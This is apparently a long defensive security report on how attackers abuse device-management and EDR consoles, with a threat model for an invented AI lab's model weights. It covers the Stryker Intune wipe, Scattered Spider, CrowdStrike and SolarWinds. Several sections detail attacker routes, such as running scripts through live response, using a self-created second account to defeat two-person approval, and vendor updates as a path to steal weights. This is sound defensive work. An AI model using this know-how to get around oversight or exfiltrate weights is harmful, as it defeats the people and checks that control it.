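Handala claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. BleepingComputer's source put the number at nearly 80,000 devices.

The lower figure means 1.4 devices per employee, about what you would expect if everyone had a laptop and many people also had an enrolled phone. The higher figure means 3.6. Handala also said it had forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries, but Stryker's website listed employees in only 61. The group publishes such claims to frighten people, so it has an incentive to exaggerate.

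The two figures may not measure the same thing. The source counted devices wiped through Intune, while Handala's count included servers, which Intune generally doesn't manage. Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026) found that the group typically works by hand inside a victim's network and uses several wiping methods at once, so it could have erased other machines without Intune. But no account from Stryker or its investigators describes this, and 80,000 is the better estimate.

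### How the attackers got the login

Two explanations appeared within days. In one, published on 12 March, Piazza and colleagues at Unit 42 wrote that Handala's recent destructive attacks "reportedly" involved phishing and administrative access through Intune. Unit 42 was also helping Stryker investigate, but the post draws on public reports and the firm's general knowledge of the group, not on evidence from inside Stryker.

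The second, more specific explanation is that Handala used passwords stolen by infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords from infected computers. Criminals trade these passwords in bulk. Alon Gal of the security firm Hudson Rock found logins for Stryker administrator accounts in these collections, along with dozens for its Microsoft services and device management. He concluded that Handala "likely just used infostealer logs", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Iranian Hackers Likely Used Malware-Stolen Credentials in Stryker Breach*. Most of the logins were months or years old, so Stryker had had time to change them.

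Gal's discovery shows that attackers could have bought a login, but not that they did. Many large companies would probably find some of their passwords in the same collections. An old password also fails if its owner has changed it or if the login requires a second step. Notebookcheck noted that this was not a confirmed forensic finding and that Stryker had not verified it.

On 23 March, Stryker withdrew its statement that there had been no malware. It said its investigation had found that the intruder used a malicious file to run commands that hid activity on the company's systems. The file could not spread. Stryker did not say when the intruder had installed it or how they had first got in, and no forensic account of the login seems to have appeared since.

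The common description of Stryker as an attack without malware fits the wipe, as far as anyone has reported, but not the whole intrusion.

### Why security software had nothing to detect

Most wipers are malicious programs that overwrite a host's files. Endpoint security software can stop such a program by recognising its code or by detecting an unfamiliar process that has started destroying data.

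Each device at Stryker received a reset order from its management console, sent by an account with permission to issue it. The device then reset itself using a function of its own operating system. No step required an unfamiliar file on the device, and nothing distinguished the order from one that Stryker's IT staff might send after an employee lost a phone. The reset erased the security software along with everything else on the disk.

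The console showed signs of an attack. Companies rarely create a new Global Administrator in the middle of the night, and they almost never wipe their whole fleet. Piazza and colleagues recommend that a system outside Intune monitor its audit log and automatically lock an administrator's account if it tries to wipe more than, say, five or ten devices in a short time. At an even pace, 80,000 wipes in three hours is more than seven per second, so an alarm set at ten would have gone off within two seconds. If locking the account had taken a minute, Stryker would have lost about 450 devices.

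That calculation rests on assumptions that favor the defender. The attackers may have sent the orders in large batches, and a Global Administrator might have been able to switch off the alarm or use a second account. Endpoint security software might have caught them earlier, though, since the malicious file that Stryker found was on one of its systems, and an infostealer, if there was one, had to run on somebody's computer. That computer could have been an employee's own, where Stryker would not have seen the infection.

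### Handala and Iran's intelligence ministry

Handala presents itself as a group of pro-Palestinian activists. Krebs on Security reported that the group called the attack revenge for a 28 February missile strike on a school in Iran that killed at least 175 people, mostly children. Check Point Research describes Handala as an online persona of Void Manticore, a hacking group affiliated with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security.

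The US government has also linked the ministry to the attack. On 19 March, the Justice Department announced that it had seized four web domains that it said the ministry used for psychological operations. The FBI had connected the domains to one another through shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and common methods. The department said the ministry had used one of them to claim credit for an attack on an American medical technology firm. Neither the department nor an FBI affidavit named the firm, but Cybersecurity Dive found that the details in the affidavit match Stryker.

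This is good evidence about who runs Handala. The public evidence that Handala carried out the attack is weaker, consisting largely of the group's claim and its logo on Stryker's login pages. There is little reason to doubt the claim, though, because nobody else has taken responsibility and the attack fits the group's record.

The Justice Department called the incident a "destructive malware attack", which doesn't match Stryker's account of the wipe. The U.S. seizure of Handala's domains achieved little, since the group's website was running again a day later, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026).

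### CISA's alert of 18 March

A week after the attack, CISA urged American organisations to secure their device management systems. Microsoft and Stryker both contributed to the alert, which makes it the closest thing to official confirmation of the unnamed sources' claims about Intune.

CISA advised organisations to give each administrative role only the permissions it needs and to limit which users and devices it covers. It also advised them to require phishing-resistant logins, use Entra ID to block unauthorised access to powerful functions, and turn on Multi Admin Approval, Intune's form of two-person approval, for sensitive changes. CISA wrote the advice for Intune but said the principles apply to other management software.

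The alert is advisory, and it leaves much of the work to the organisations that follow it. The consultancy HALOCK notes that Intune Administrators and Help Desk Operators can use remote wipe, as well as Global Administrators. A company that protected only its most senior accounts would therefore leave many others able to wipe devices. Phishing-resistant login also does not protect automated accounts with device management permissions, because no person logs in to them. Piazza and colleagues advise companies to list these accounts.

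CISA's list of actions that should require two-person approval includes scripts, applications and configurations as well as wipes. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that Microsoft's guidance also groups script deployment with device wipes. Requiring approval only for wipes would protect a company against another attack like Handala's but would do little to stop an attacker from using the console to steal data.

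### A script instead of a wipe

A thief with the same login would not wipe an administrator's laptop, because that would destroy the keys and sessions on it. The thief could instead use a script to read them and leave the laptop working.

The console also helps an intruder choose a target. It lists the devices, their users and often their software, so the intruder can find the few laptops that belong to people who run servers. Security researchers quoted by SecurityBrief US warned that configuration data from a device management system can help attackers move deeper into a network.

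An alarm set to go off at ten wipes would not detect a script sent to an administrator's laptop. A higher threshold for scripts would not help much either, because administrators routinely send scripts to thousands of computers and the thief needs to reach only one. A better alarm would go off for any script aimed at an administrator's laptop, however few devices it covered. These alarms should be infrequent enough to tolerate, since there are few such laptops and their settings seldom need to change.

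Published accounts of the Stryker attack describe no such script. Forrester's *The Stryker Attack* raised the possibility that the attackers had taken access tokens and digital certificates from managed devices, and advised employees to change their passwords as a precaution. Handala claimed to have stolen about 50 terabytes of data, and The Record reported that the group had posted information taken from Stryker. Stryker's investigators found no evidence that the intruder had accessed the systems of customers, suppliers or partners, but that finding does not cover Stryker's own data.

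The 50-terabyte figure is uncertain because it comes from the same people who claimed 200,000 devices. If it is true, the attackers were probably inside long before the wipe. Copying that much in three hours would take a steady 37 gigabits per second, and at a more ordinary one gigabit per second it would take between four and five days. It would also mean that Stryker failed to stop a transfer many times the size of some frontier models' weights.

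Iranian groups have followed covert intrusions with destructive attacks before. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, describes one group, Scarred Manticore, breaking in and gathering intelligence for a time, then passing its access to Void Manticore for the destructive stage. Victims in those cases may have seen no clear sign of trouble until the spying was over. It is not known whether the Stryker attack involved a similar handover.

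There is a firmer precedent for covert use in another management tool. APT32, a group known mainly for spying, sent malware through a McAfee console as a deployment task. Mandiant's testers, working with the client's permission, showed that the technique works in Intune by using it to gain the top role in Entra ID. How often spies have used Intune this way is much harder to say, because covert use is less visible than a wipe. Stryker's employees learned of the attack from blank screens, but a company with one stolen administrator session would have to find a single script among all those its own staff had sent.

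## Endpoint security consoles and vendor updates

An EDR system records what programs do on every host, so it is one of the few tools that might detect a single malicious script on an administrator's laptop. But anyone who controls its console can also get root on those hosts. The vendor has similar power because it sends updates to all its customers' agents. In July 2024, one faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

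### From an event to a response

Security firms usually call an EDR agent a *sensor*. Suppose an employee opens an attached document, and the word processor starts a command shell that downloads and runs a program.

1. The sensor notes each event as it happens, including which program started which, the files they opened and the addresses they contacted.
2. It sends these records, called telemetry, to the console, which usually runs in the vendor's cloud.
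3. Software on the host and in the cloud compares the events with patterns from earlier attacks. Starting a command shell is ordinary, but word processors rarely do it, so the console raises an alert.
4. The sensor may stop the program by itself. An analyst can then cut the host off from the network, collect files from it or open a live response session to look around.

On Windows, part of the sensor has traditionally run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has total control of the computer. The Windows specialist Pavel Yosifovich told Cybersecurity Dive (Geller, 2026) that software in the kernel can examine a new program and stop it before it does anything. Software outside the kernel has traditionally been notified of the program only after it started, which may be too late. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

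Live response is the console feature that most resembles a remote monitoring platform. In Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's EDR product, an analyst picks a device from a list in the web console, and Microsoft opens a command window for it. Appel's *How to troubleshoot Live Response in Defender for Endpoint* describes this as a remote shell connection built into the portal.

### What each power is worth to a thief

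EDR consoles grant several powers besides live response. The table below ranks them by how useful each would be to someone who wants to copy model weights and has no other access. The last column gives the Defender permission that grants each power.

| Rank | Power | Use to a thief of weights | Defender permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running scripts through live response | Read the weights or an administrator's keys with full rights, and start a transfer | Advanced live response |
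| 2 | Changing the console's roles and settings | Grant themselves the power to run scripts, though colleagues may notice the change | Portal system settings |
| 3 | Collecting files | Copy keys, passwords and code; terabytes of weights would be slow and conspicuous | Basic live response |
| 4 | Adding exclusions or allowed programs | Run a program without raising an alert, given another way onto the host | Security settings |
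| 5 | Removing the sensor | Stop the recording, though a host that falls silent may itself attract attention | Security settings |
| 6 | Isolating a host | Very little, except to hinder defenders by cutting off their computers | Response |

A thief who already has root on a cluster host would probably rank exclusions first, since the sensor is the main obstacle. Someone who wants to wreck the company would rank isolation near the top, because isolating every host at once would stop most work.

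Isolating a device also does not protect it from the console. According to Microsoft, an isolated device loses its other network connections but stays connected to the Defender service. Analysts need that connection to investigate an infected laptop, but an intruder who controls the console can also use it to send commands to a host that the defenders believe they have cut off.

### Which roles amount to root

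Microsoft divides live response permissions into two levels. The basic level lets users start a session, run read-only commands and download files. The advanced level also lets them upload files and run scripts. These scripts run with the sensor's rights, so anyone with advanced live response has the equivalent of root on every host their role covers.

The basic level is much safer for most purposes because its holders can't change anything. But someone stealing weights only needs to read files, including the SSH keys on an administrator's laptop, so a lab should draw the same arrows for both levels.

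Some people can get root in two steps. Only holders of Defender's default administrator role can change roles and device groups for the whole portal, so they can give themselves live response and then use it to get root. Microsoft also tells customers to edit roles from an account with the Security Administrator role in Entra ID. Defender also has a simpler permission model, which offers only full or read-only access and ties both to Entra ID roles. An identity administrator who can assign those roles controls the EDR console. The arrow P→E represents this control in the invented lab.

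The permission to manage alerts carries a less obvious risk. Microsoft notes that it lets analysts edit device labels. If a company uses labels to decide which devices each role covers, this creates the weakness that Naunheim and Christensen described in Intune.

Appel lists separate settings for live response in general, live response on servers, and unsigned scripts, so a company could use live response on laptops and keep it off its servers. That helps if an attacker steals an analyst's login but not if they steal an administrator's, because an administrator can turn the setting back on.

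A Microsoft guide shows how security staff can use live response to run a performance script on servers that a separate infrastructure team manages and that they otherwise have no access to. This solves a common problem, but a company that deliberately kept its security staff off those servers might not realize that they can still run scripts there.

Dividing the roles properly shortens the list of people who can reach the weights. Suppose that five of the invented lab's 30 analysts keep advanced live response, ten have the basic level, and 15 can only read alerts. Removing those 15 cuts the list from 116 people to 101. With the same independent 1% risk per person, the yearly chance that an attacker compromises at least one person on the list drops from 69% to 64%. If the lab also took the basic level away from the ten, who may seldom need it, the chance would be 60%.

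### Intruders in the EDR console

The best-documented abuse of EDR consoles involves a loose group of English-speaking criminals who phone help desks and pretend to be employees. Security firms call the group Scattered Spider, Octo Tempest and UNC3944, among other names. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023) reported that the group used the remote-shell functions of EDR tools already installed on victims' networks to run commands and raise its access.

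The FBI and CISA updated the advisory on 29 July 2025 with five agencies from Canada, Australia and Britain. The new version drops that sentence and mentions EDR only as a recommended way to spot unusual connections between hosts. The group may have stopped using EDR, or the agencies may have had no newer cases. The agencies wrote that another of the group's old methods, adding a rogue identity provider, was no longer a known current technique, but they made no such statement about EDR. Microsoft's *Protecting customers from Octo Tempest attacks across multiple industries* (2025), published two weeks earlier, still listed "Leveraging EDR and management tooling" among the group's methods, so it would be unwise to take the change in the advisory as a sign that the group has stopped.

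In October 2023, Microsoft reported that the group had taken over the accounts of security staff and used EDR and device management tools to weaken or remove other security products, install remote monitoring software, and let its own programs run. It also used these tools to steal files, including files of passwords and databases of Signal messages. To keep the staff from noticing, it changed their mailbox rules to delete warning emails from security vendors.

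For an AI lab, the stolen files are the most relevant part. An attacker seeking model weights could take a file of passwords through an EDR console in the same way, even though this group wanted money and much of what it did was noisy.

Microsoft's *Octo Tempest Ransomware & Extortion* describes one intrusion by the Octo Tempest group. The group persuaded the victim's help desk to remove a privileged user's second login step, then reset the password. It learned from internal documents how to connect to the company's network, where it found credentials for the EDR console. It changed the console's settings to allow a known ransomware program. The EDR system raised alerts, but nobody acted on them. The group then sent the ransomware to all systems through the company's own device management system.

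This attack is close to the help desk's path in the invented lab, with the EDR console in place of the configuration server. None of the steps required a flaw in the EDR product. A rule that alerted someone outside the security team to every newly allowed program might have exposed the attack before the encryption began, if that person was watching the alerts.

The same case also provides the best argument for having EDR. Hosts running Microsoft's antivirus or EDR product detected and blocked the ransomware, while hosts without adequate protection were encrypted. Microsoft's responders then used an EDR system to block the group's tools and isolate infected machines. The account also promotes products that Microsoft sells, but the pattern is what one would expect.

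Other evidence is thinner. Dark Reading's *Scattered Spider Pivots to SaaS Application Attacks* reports Mandiant's finding that the group had entered victims' CrowdStrike consoles and other cloud services in attacks that often relied on stolen logins to a shared sign-on page. Nobody seems to have published a count of such cases, and almost all the public ones involve this group. Spies would also have good reasons to use an EDR console, since analysts open remote sessions every day and one more would attract little attention, so the lack of public cases is hard to interpret.

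### The vendor as a controller of the fleet

The engineers at a company's EDR vendor write programs that run as root on the company's hosts, and they usually operate the console as well. The company cannot interview these engineers or limit their roles, as it can with its own analysts. The invented lab's map should have arrows from the vendor to the EDR console, the cluster hosts and the administrators' laptops.

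The lab cannot say how many people at the vendor can approve an update, sign it or change the machines that build it. A good vendor will keep this number low and protect its systems better than most of its customers could, but it is also a far more attractive target than any one customer.

Customers usually accept updates automatically because a new attack technique may spread within hours, and a sensor that can't recognise it is of limited use. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 showed that distributing updates this quickly can cause damage even without malicious intent.

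### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike updates its sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the program, which customers can delay so that most of their hosts stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sends out small content files, such as Channel File 291, that specify what behaviour the existing program should look for.

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike released a new version of the file "as part of regular operations", according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update was meant to gather telemetry on new ways of abusing named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Windows computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed,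 less than 1% of all Windows computers.

Windows crashed because the new kind of detection had 21 inputs, but the part of the sensor that applied it received only 20. The Hacker News (2024) calls this mismatch the most prominent of several shortcomings. Earlier content files accepted any value for the last input, so the sensor never read it. The July file specified a value, so the sensor tried to read a twenty-first input that didn't exist and accessed memory it should not have. This crashed Windows because the sensor was running in the kernel. CrowdStrike's checking program was also written to expect 21 inputs, so it approved the file. The company had tested the new detection in March and relied on that test.

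Hosts that customers had kept a version behind as a precaution also crashed, because that setting applied only to versions of the program, and content files went to all hosts at once. CrowdStrike tested new versions on its own computers and with early adopters first, but it did not release content in stages. It had treated the content files as data, although a mistake in data can crash a program too.

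A staged release would have prevented most of the crashes, because they began at once. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of hosts and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have gone without a new detection for that hour, which seems a minor loss because the file only gathered telemetry.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already loaded it. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days later. Geller reports losses of more than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains,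 they don't use Channel File 291.

An attacker who controlled the same channel could probably cause a similar outage on purpose. Stealing data through it would be harder, because a content file can only make the sensor do what its program already allows. An attacker who wanted data would do better to distribute a malicious version of the program itself, as attackers did in 2020 with another widely used administrative tool.

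### SolarWinds and the update nobody noticed

SolarWinds Orion monitors networks and servers. Its access is similar to that of an EDR product because it connects to much of a company's network and often stores credentials for the systems it monitors. Attackers broke into SolarWinds and altered Orion's build process. SolarWinds then signed the altered software with its genuine certificate and published it in ordinary updates between March and June 2020.

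Up to 18,000 customers installed the malicious update. It stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then contacted the attackers and waited for instructions. The attackers followed up on only a few of these customers, which the White House later counted as nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly one in every 165 organisations that had installed the update. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

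| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | SolarWinds, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor sent | A faulty content file | A malicious version of the program |
| Intent | None | Spying |
| Reach | About 8.5 million computers | Up to 18,000 organisations |
| Visible effect | Immediate crashes | None |
| Time until the vendor knew | Minutes | About nine months |
| Effect of a staged release | Would have stopped most of the damage | Little or none |

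A staged release would not have exposed the malicious version of SolarWinds Orion, because servers that ran it worked normally. Checking its signature would not have helped either, because the signature was genuine. A customer who waited two weeks before installing any update would have avoided the CrowdStrike crash, if content files could have been delayed. Avoiding the SolarWinds attack the same way would have required a delay of up to nine months, during which the customer would have gone without security fixes.

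SolarWinds is the closer parallel for stealing model weights. The attackers had access to thousands of organisations but exploited very few of them, presumably because each further break-in raised the risk of discovery. An intruder at an EDR vendor who wanted one lab's weights could be even more selective. If the vendor can send an update to a single customer, other customers would never receive the malicious version and so could not find it.

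A victim with unusually good investigators finally exposed the operation. A lab that relies on other customers to spot bad updates would not be protected from one made only for that lab. Limiting servers to a short list of approved addresses is a partial defence. The malicious version of Orion had to contact the attackers before they could use it, so this limit would have kept them out. The defence is harder to apply to an EDR sensor, which must connect to its vendor's cloud to work normally, because an attacker inside the vendor might use that same connection.

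### What vendors and Microsoft have changed

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists fixes to the process that had failed: automated tests for every existing type of detection, and more stages and acceptance checks before content reaches all customers. Within a week of the outage, Data Center Knowledge's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* (2024) reported that the company had also promised customers more control over when content updates arrive.

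Microsoft took longer because it wanted to change Windows. In November 2024 it announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, which includes a way to repair computers remotely when they can't start. It also tightened the rules for the roughly 100 security vendors in its programme and began to require gradual updates, which Microsoft says vendors now release to one group of devices after another.

The most ambitious change is to let security products work outside the kernel, where a fault is much less likely to crash the computer. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected vendors a private preview in July 2025. Microsoft made the new Windows endpoint security platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, although Geller had written that March that customers might wait years for results.

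Microsoft's *What's next* gives dates for the first products. Sophos plans to support the platform before the end of 2026, as does Bitdefender with its free antivirus. CrowdStrike plans to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft's own Defender should reach preview. Several other vendors plan to add support in the first half of 2027.

Experts had doubted that security products running outside the kernel could match those inside it. Yosifovich's concern about speed may be partly out of date, since the new platform lets products block events as well as observe them. The concern about tampering is harder to dismiss. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, pointed out to Geller that outside the kernel a security product has the same standing as the malware it is trying to stop, so each can try to shut down the other. CrowdStrike doesn't seem ready to leave the kernel. Its executive Alex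 Ionescu describes the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have. Tony Anscombe of the security firm ESET had expected this mix of protection inside and outside the kernel.

Almost all of these changes address accidents. A sensor outside the kernel still runs with full rights, so an analyst can use it to run scripts, and the vendor can replace it with a malicious version. The new platform also applies only to Windows, while most servers with AI chips run Linux. The lab's laptops will be less likely to crash, but its weights are about as exposed to the vendor as they were in 2024.

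### What telemetry gives away

A typical sensor sends telemetry off the host all day, including the full command that started each program. At an AI lab, the command for a training job may include the model's size, the data it uses and the settings the researchers chose. The EDR vendor's cloud is therefore another place that holds the kind of know-how RAND found hard to contain. Commands also sometimes contain passwords, though careful engineers avoid this.

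The records of connections and logins also show which hosts read from the weight storage, who administers them and when those people usually work. A thief with read-only access to the console could draw a good control graph of the lab without accessing any of its servers.

Some systems also send whole files to the vendor. Microsoft Defender's administrators control its automated file uploads. These uploads help vendors study new malware, but a lab's unpublished tools may look just as unfamiliar to a sensor. If the sensor flags one, the system may send the vendor a copy of the lab's code. The weights are unlikely to leave this way because they are far larger than any sample a vendor would want.

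The alerts may be the most valuable part of the console to an intruder who is already inside. The FBI and CISA found that Scattered Spider often searches victims' Slack, Teams and email for signs that somebody has noticed the intrusion, and that its members join the calls victims hold to respond to it. Anyone who can read the EDR console can see what the defenders see, including which actions raised an alert. In the invented lab, the 15 analysts who can only read alerts have no path to the weights, but an intruder with one of their logins could hide the theft much more easily.

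### Whether to put a sensor on the cluster hosts

Without sensors on its cluster hosts, the lab knows less about them than about its other machines, although they most need protection. Intruders can reach a cluster host through the configuration server, a stolen SSH key or a flaw in another program, and the lab might never notice one who was less conspicuous than the Salt miners. Mandiant's *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025) advises organisations to install EDR on all managed devices. It also warns of attackers "weaponizing" these tools and recommends limiting who can administer them.

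With a sensor, the lab adds its analysts and its vendor to the people who can reach the weights. Both concerns are reasonable, so the answer depends on how large each risk is. Let *r* be the yearly chance that an intruder reaches a cluster host by some route other than EDR, and *s* the share of those cases in which the sensor helps the lab stop the theft in time. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a theft through the EDR console or the vendor that would not happen without the sensor. The sensor makes the weights safer when

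*r* × *s* > *a*

Suppose that *r* is 4% and that the sensor prevents the theft in half of these cases, or 2% of years. On the same assumptions as before, the chance that an attacker compromises at least one of 30 analysts is 26% a year. If one such case in 20 led to a theft, *a* would be 1.3%, leaving out the vendor. On these figures, the lab should install the sensor, because it would prevent more thefts than it would cause.

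If the lab has secured its cluster well and *r* is only 1%, the sensor prevents a theft in 0.5% of years and adds one in 1.3%, so it does more harm than good. The better a lab protects its servers in other ways, the weaker the case for a sensor that 30 people can use to run commands. If only five people have live response, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 4.9%. That lowers *a* to about 0.25%, and the sensor is worth having even on the well-protected cluster.

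These figures are invented, and two of them are especially uncertain. The sensor may help in far fewer than half of cases, because someone has to act on its alerts before the transfer ends, and in Microsoft's case nobody did. The figure for *a* may be too high, since taking the sensor off the cluster hosts does not remove the analysts' path through the administrators' laptops. The vendor's share of *a* is almost a guess. SolarWinds shows it isn't zero, but one case is little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

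For an ordinary company, the sensor is almost certainly worth the risk, because intruders and ransomware are common and takeovers of EDR vendors appear to be rare. A lab has more reason to hesitate, but instead of removing the sensor, it could use one that records events without accepting remote commands, or put the cluster in a separate tenant with very few administrators. Either option would keep much of the visibility and leave most analysts unable to run code on the cluster. The vendor could still do so for as long as the sensor installs its updates.

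## Controls on consoles and their administrators

Attackers can reach a console through a flaw in the server, a stolen login, the vendor's updates, or an upstream input such as a code repository. No control covers all four routes. A control that keeps attackers from exploiting a flaw in the console, as happened in the Salt and VSA attacks, may do nothing against a stolen login, the apparent cause of the Stryker attack.

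### Taking the console off the internet

A firewall can block every connection to the console except those from known addresses or a private network. Outsiders then can't exploit a flaw in the server, even a zero-day, because they can't connect to it. F-Secure advised Salt users to restrict connections this way, and Algolia followed the advice with thousands of servers.

Restricting network access to the console is harder with laptops, which have to reach it from homes and hotels. The organisation can require laptops to join a private network first, or it can hide the administrators' pages and expose only the part that agents contact. The second option is cheaper but riskier. Kaseya's credential leak was on the agent download page, so a provider that hid only its login page would still have been exposed.

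The firewall doesn't help against an intruder who already controls a managed host. It also doesn't stop malicious updates or merged changes, which arrive over connections it permits. Customers can't hide Intune's website, but *Hardening Intune* (Perez, 2026) recommends admitting administrators only from office and VPN addresses. This restriction makes a stolen password harder to use but doesn't protect against a flaw in Microsoft's servers.

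### Security keys and dedicated workstations

A fake login page can capture a password and a six-digit code and use both within seconds. A hardware security key signs a challenge that includes the website's address, so a signature made for the fake site doesn't work on the real one. This makes the login phishing-resistant, but it doesn't protect the session that follows.

A dedicated administrative workstation is a locked-down computer used only for privileged work. It makes session theft less likely, as it has no email or general web browsing, where many infections begin. Perez would let administrators access Intune only from these machines and would buy at least two for each critical job.

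Perez also suggests keeping at least one recovery workstation out of Intune, so that a fleet-wide wipe can't erase it. A lab worried about theft should keep all of its administrators' dedicated workstations out, because Mandiant's testers used Intune to run code on such workstations, then waited for a user to activate a privileged role. Someone would then have to update the workstations by hand or through a second, smaller console.

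Emergency accounts are another weak point. Perez exempts them from the rule that enforces phishing-resistant login, so that a mistake in the rule can't lock everybody out, but still wants them to use security keys, kept in a safe. A company that skips the keys leaves a powerful account with a weak login. The help desk can also undo the protection if it is able to register a new key for a caller who claims to be an administrator and to have lost theirs.

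### Privileges that expire and roles with limits

With just-in-time access, administrators hold a powerful role only for a short period after they request it. Perez recommends at most four hours for Intune roles and one hour for Global Administrator.

The hypothetical lab has 15 device managers. With permanent roles, they hold their privileges for a combined 15 × 168 = 2,520 hours a week. If each instead activates the role twice a week for four hours at a time, the total falls by 95%, to 120 hours.

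Just-in-time access reduces the risk by less than that. Perez lets Intune administrators activate their own role by giving a reason and repeating multi-factor authentication, so an attacker who can pass that authentication can also activate the role. An attacker who controls the administrator's computer can wait a few days for the administrator to activate it. Just-in-time access works best against forgotten accounts, old passwords and attackers in a hurry. Each activation takes about a minute, and the feature requires a more expensive Entra ID licence.

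Limited roles reduce what an attacker can do with a stolen login. Perez proposes five custom roles for Intune, of which only the most senior can wipe devices. Administrators can also use labels, which Intune calls scope tags, to restrict each role to particular devices. Microsoft warns that without scope tags, one compromised account can affect the whole environment.

These limits need regular updates as people change jobs and new devices arrive. They also depend on who can change the roles. Perez assigns to tier zero the Intune Role Administrator, the only built-in Intune role that can assign permissions to other administrators. The limits don't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the server, because that attacker isn't using a role.

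### What Multi Admin Approval covers

Two-person approval prevents even a fully privileged administrator from acting alone. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the process in Intune. An administrator submits a change with a written reason, and Intune holds it until a different administrator, from a group the company has chosen, approves or rejects it. If it is approved, the first administrator returns to complete the change. A request expires if nobody acts on it within three days.

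A company has to set up a separate rule for each kind of change. The available rules cover applications, scripts, compliance policies, configuration policies made in Intune's settings catalogue, administrators' roles and device categories. Another covers wiping a device, retiring it (removing company data and management) or deleting its record.

The rule for scripts applies only to Windows, so a script for a Mac apparently needs no second approval. That is a serious gap for a lab whose engineers use Macs. *Multi Admin Approval in Intune* (Reinhard, 2026) adds that the rules don't cover app protection policies or the profiles that set up new Windows computers. Reading needs no approval either.

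A larger gap, until June 2026, was that a program with its own account could deploy scripts or wipe devices without approval. Three days after the Stryker attack, Microsoft (2026) said that approval also applied to Intune's programming interfaces, but this was true only when a program acted for a signed-in person. Reinhard pointed out the gap in April. *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls* (Reinhard, 2026) reports that Microsoft closed it in its June release. A person must now approve a program's changes, and programs cannot approve requests.

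This creates a problem for programs that run unattended. Patch My PC, which sells automatic patching for Intune, says such products exist to create and update applications without human involvement. Companies can exempt a program from a rule if a second administrator agrees. Reinhard expects many to do so but warns that every exemption is a bypass. An exemption for applications is especially broad because Intune can install applications as SYSTEM. Anyone who steals the exempted patching program's credentials could run code on every computer it serves.

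Requiring approval also delays changes. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* lists this delay as a risk, along with giving the wrong people the power to approve. Intune sends no notification when a request arrives, so a request for an urgent fix may go unread unless the requester phones an approver or the company builds its own alerts.

### Switching it off, or creating the second approver

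An Intune Administrator or anyone with a custom role that includes the permission can delete an approval rule. Reinhard reports that changes to the rules always need a second approval.

There may be an exception. A company that turns on the rule for roles before setting up its approvers properly can be left unable to make the changes that would fix the problem. Microsoft advises deleting that rule and waiting a few minutes, and doesn't mention a second approval for the deletion. A company should test whether one account can delete the rule in its own tenant, and set an alert for all rule deletions.

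A more basic weakness is that Intune requires approval from a second account, which can belong to the same person. Approvers are members of an Entra ID group, so a Global Administrator can create an account, add it to the group and use it to approve their own request. Someone with a lesser role may be able to do the same if they can edit the group or reset an approver's login. In the invented lab, the security of approval by two device managers would therefore still depend on the five identity administrators and the 20 help-desk workers who can reset those administrators' logins.

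Reinhard suggests using a type of group that can hold administrative roles and that fewer people can edit. It also helps to require approval before anyone becomes a Global Administrator, and to alert people outside the identity team when the group changes. But none of these measures fully protects the approval from the people who run the identity provider.

Reinhard writes that requiring approval for wipes would have stopped the Stryker attack "dead in its tracks", but also that it does not protect against a compromised Global Administrator. If the attackers created a Global Administrator account, as BleepingComputer's source said, the approval requirement would probably have delayed them and produced more warning signs, such as a new member in the approver group, but might not have stopped them. The law firm Alston & Bird writes only that the control addresses "some of the activity" in the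 incident.

### Jobs that the host checks for itself

Approval inside the console gives no protection against an attacker who exploits the server, because the server's own software enforces it. Someone who can run commands there can skip the step or mark an order as approved, and the hosts cannot distinguish that order from a properly approved one.

To stop this attacker, the host has to demand something that the server can't produce. A digital signature works if the signing key is somewhere else:

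1. An engineer writes a job, and a colleague reviews the exact text.
2. A separate signing system signs the text, together with the list of hosts it is meant for and an expiry date. The private key never leaves this system.
3. The console delivers the signed job.
4. A small program on each host checks the signature against a public key stored there. It refuses any job that someone has altered, that has expired, or that is meant for another host.

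An attacker who controls the console can still withhold jobs or resend one that hasn't expired, but can't issue a new one. If hosts require signatures from two people, each with their own key, no console administrator can waive two-person approval.

The location of the key matters. Salt's minions also checked their orders, but the secrets behind that check were on the master.

Perez recommends a weaker version for Intune. The company signs its scripts in PowerShell, Windows' main scripting language, and sets Windows to refuse unsigned ones. But the company sets that rule through Intune, so anyone who controls Intune can probably turn it off first. The rule still helps against a stolen account that can deploy scripts but can't change configuration. Ansible's pull mode comes closer to the full design because a host can check the signature on the repository's latest change before it applies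 the playbook. An attacker who took over only the service that stores the repository then couldn't make the host apply a malicious change.

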